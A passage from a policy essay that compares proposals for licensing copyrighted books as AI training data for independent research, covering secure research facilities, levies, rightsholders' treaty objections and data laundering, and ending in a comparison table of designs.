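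The best-known attempt to build a shared collection of books is the Public Interest Corpus, a project by Authors Alliance and Northeastern University's library. It began with a grant to plan a training collection drawn from library holdings, because libraries have scanned millions of books that independent researchers can't easily use. A library can let anyone download public-domain books. For books still in copyright, it would need permission, a new copyright exception or a strong fair use argument, and might have to keep the files under its own control.

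Secure facilities let researchers work with text they can't take away. The HathiTrust Research Center, which serves scholars studying a large library of scanned books, developed virtual machines for this purpose. A researcher installed software while the machine was online, then switched it to a secure mode that gave access to the books and disconnected the machine from the internet. Staff reviewed the results before releasing them.

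A facility like this could make replication easier than a licence would, because a second laboratory could visit and use the same frozen copy of the dataset. But the facility would need far more computing power than most text-mining projects require. The university's training run takes about 58,000 GPU-hours, which would occupy 64 chips for nearly 38 days.

Releasing the results would also be harder. Staff can check a table of word counts by reading it, but they can't do that with a model with 7 billion parameters, which is a file of about 14 gigabytes. They would have to prompt the model with the openings of many books and see whether it continued them word for word. This test can find memorised passages but can't prove there are none. If the facility refused to release the weights, it could still let interpretability researchers study the model on site, but nobody could build on it elsewhere.

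The Norwegian National Library has shown that this kind of institution can produce useful evidence. The library and its partners trained comparable models with and without copyrighted material and found that books and newspapers generally improved performance in Norwegian, although fiction tended not to help. Most independent groups could not have run that comparison, because they don't have the library's collection.

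Money for shared datasets could come from a levy. Many European countries already add a charge to phones or blank discs to compensate artists for private copying. A levy of 0.5 percent on an AI company with revenue of $12 billion would raise $60 million a year. At HarperCollins' price, that would license 12,000 books for three years, or about 1.2 billion tokens, without the right to share them. The same money would probably buy more if spent on scanning old books and paying people to write tutorials and everyday conversation that anyone could reuse.

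Most plans would give such money only to rightsholders. Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025) argues that this is the main weakness of the Indian proposal, because AI affects a much broader system for producing and sharing information. But money spent on datasets would not go to the authors whose books companies had already used, so authors might reasonably see it as a second subsidy for AI.

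### Rightsholders' objections

Many creators want the right to refuse, which a royalty doesn't give them. A novelist who thinks chatbots are bad for literature, for example, won't be satisfied by $20 a year. SpicyIP's *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (2026) cites an informal survey in Spain, where the government had drafted an extended collective licence for AI. The authors surveyed preferred that their works not be licensed to AI developers at all.

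Licensing rules should override an author's wishes only where the public benefit is large and the harm is small. A model that a laboratory trains to test a safety method, and never sells, doesn't compete with authors' books. EU law already takes this approach by letting copyright owners opt out of commercial text and data mining but not scientific research. The case for overriding an author's wishes is weaker when a nonprofit publishes a capable model, because people could use it to write competing books.

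Rightsholders also worry that prices would be low. The News/Media Alliance predicts an "overstretched and underfunded" pool, and the Digital Creators Coalition argues that developers won't negotiate if they can use a cheap statutory licence. García's proposal gives them some reason to worry, since it sets a low price on purpose. Limiting the statutory licence to research and to developers with little or no revenue would leave the market for licences to large companies intact. Hardly any universities now buy training licences, so publishers would lose very little income from them, but publishers would also lose the chance to develop that market.

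The treaty objection is based on the Berne Convention and later agreements, which let countries allow unlicensed copying only in special cases that don't conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. Both coalitions think Australia's plans would break these rules. They may be right about the broadest versions of the plans, because a licence for all commercial training is hard to describe as a special case.

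A narrower rule would be easier to defend. The 1967 conference that adopted the test suggested that a country might allow a few photocopies without payment, especially for individual or scientific use, and larger numbers in industry if companies paid fairly. Training copies far more works than photocopying did, but the example shows that both purpose and payment matter. The Digital Creators Coalition also argues that a fund only for Australians would break a promise to treat American owners equally. Good Ancestors' separate fund may partly answer this objection, because a government has more freedom over a cultural subsidy than over a copyright royalty.

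Data laundering is the objection that bears most directly on independent research. The writer Andy Baio popularised the term in 2022 to describe companies that benefit from copying by universities and nonprofits. One of his examples was a video generator that Meta had trained partly on about 10 million clips, which academic researchers had collected from the website of Shutterstock, a stock image agency. The researchers withdrew the dataset in 2024 after Shutterstock objected, so other academics lost access to it.

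A company could exploit a research exemption by taking a laboratory's dataset, selling a model the laboratory has trained, or training its own model on that model's answers. Requiring the seller to pay deals with the second case, and would also cover the first if companies still needed a licence to train on a dataset they got from a university. The third is harder to police because a company may keep no record of which model generated its training text.

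Lawmakers could also deny the exemption to a laboratory that a company controls, as the EU already does when the company gets preferential access to the results. A ban on all company support would exclude a lot of honest research, because many university laboratories depend on donated computing. Releasing the model to everyone at the same time is better evidence that a project isn't a front for its sponsor, because the sponsor gets nothing its competitors don't. A sponsor could still use the exemption to avoid licensing, though, by choosing a project that suits its own products.

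### The designs compared

The table applies each design to what researchers do. The last three columns are mostly inferences, because the proposals deal mainly with training.

| Design | Copying text to train | Sharing the dataset | Publishing the weights | Later sale by a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's blanket licence | Free before commercial launch | Probably not covered | Probably allowed | Unclear who pays |
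| Australia's minimum number of deals | Only after enough deals | Not covered by training permission | Unclear | Unclear |
| Australia's central fund | Allowed; price for researchers unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on who must contribute |
| Extended collective licence | Allowed at the society's price | Only if the licence includes it | Depends on the licence | Seller may need its own licence |
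| Good Ancestors' permit | Allowed with a permit | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Only with consent | Only with consent | Risky without consent | Could lead to claims |
| García's compulsory licence | Only material from exclusive deals, for a fee | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Peukert's standard licence | Allowed for a regulated fee | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
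| Public data bank | Allowed | If the bank buys that right | Depends on the bank's contracts | Depends on the bank's contracts |
| Secure facility | Only inside the facility | No, but others can use the same copy there | Only after a check for memorised text | Depends on the facility's terms |
| Levy that pays for openly licensed text | Free | Free | Allowed | Allowed; seller pays the levy |
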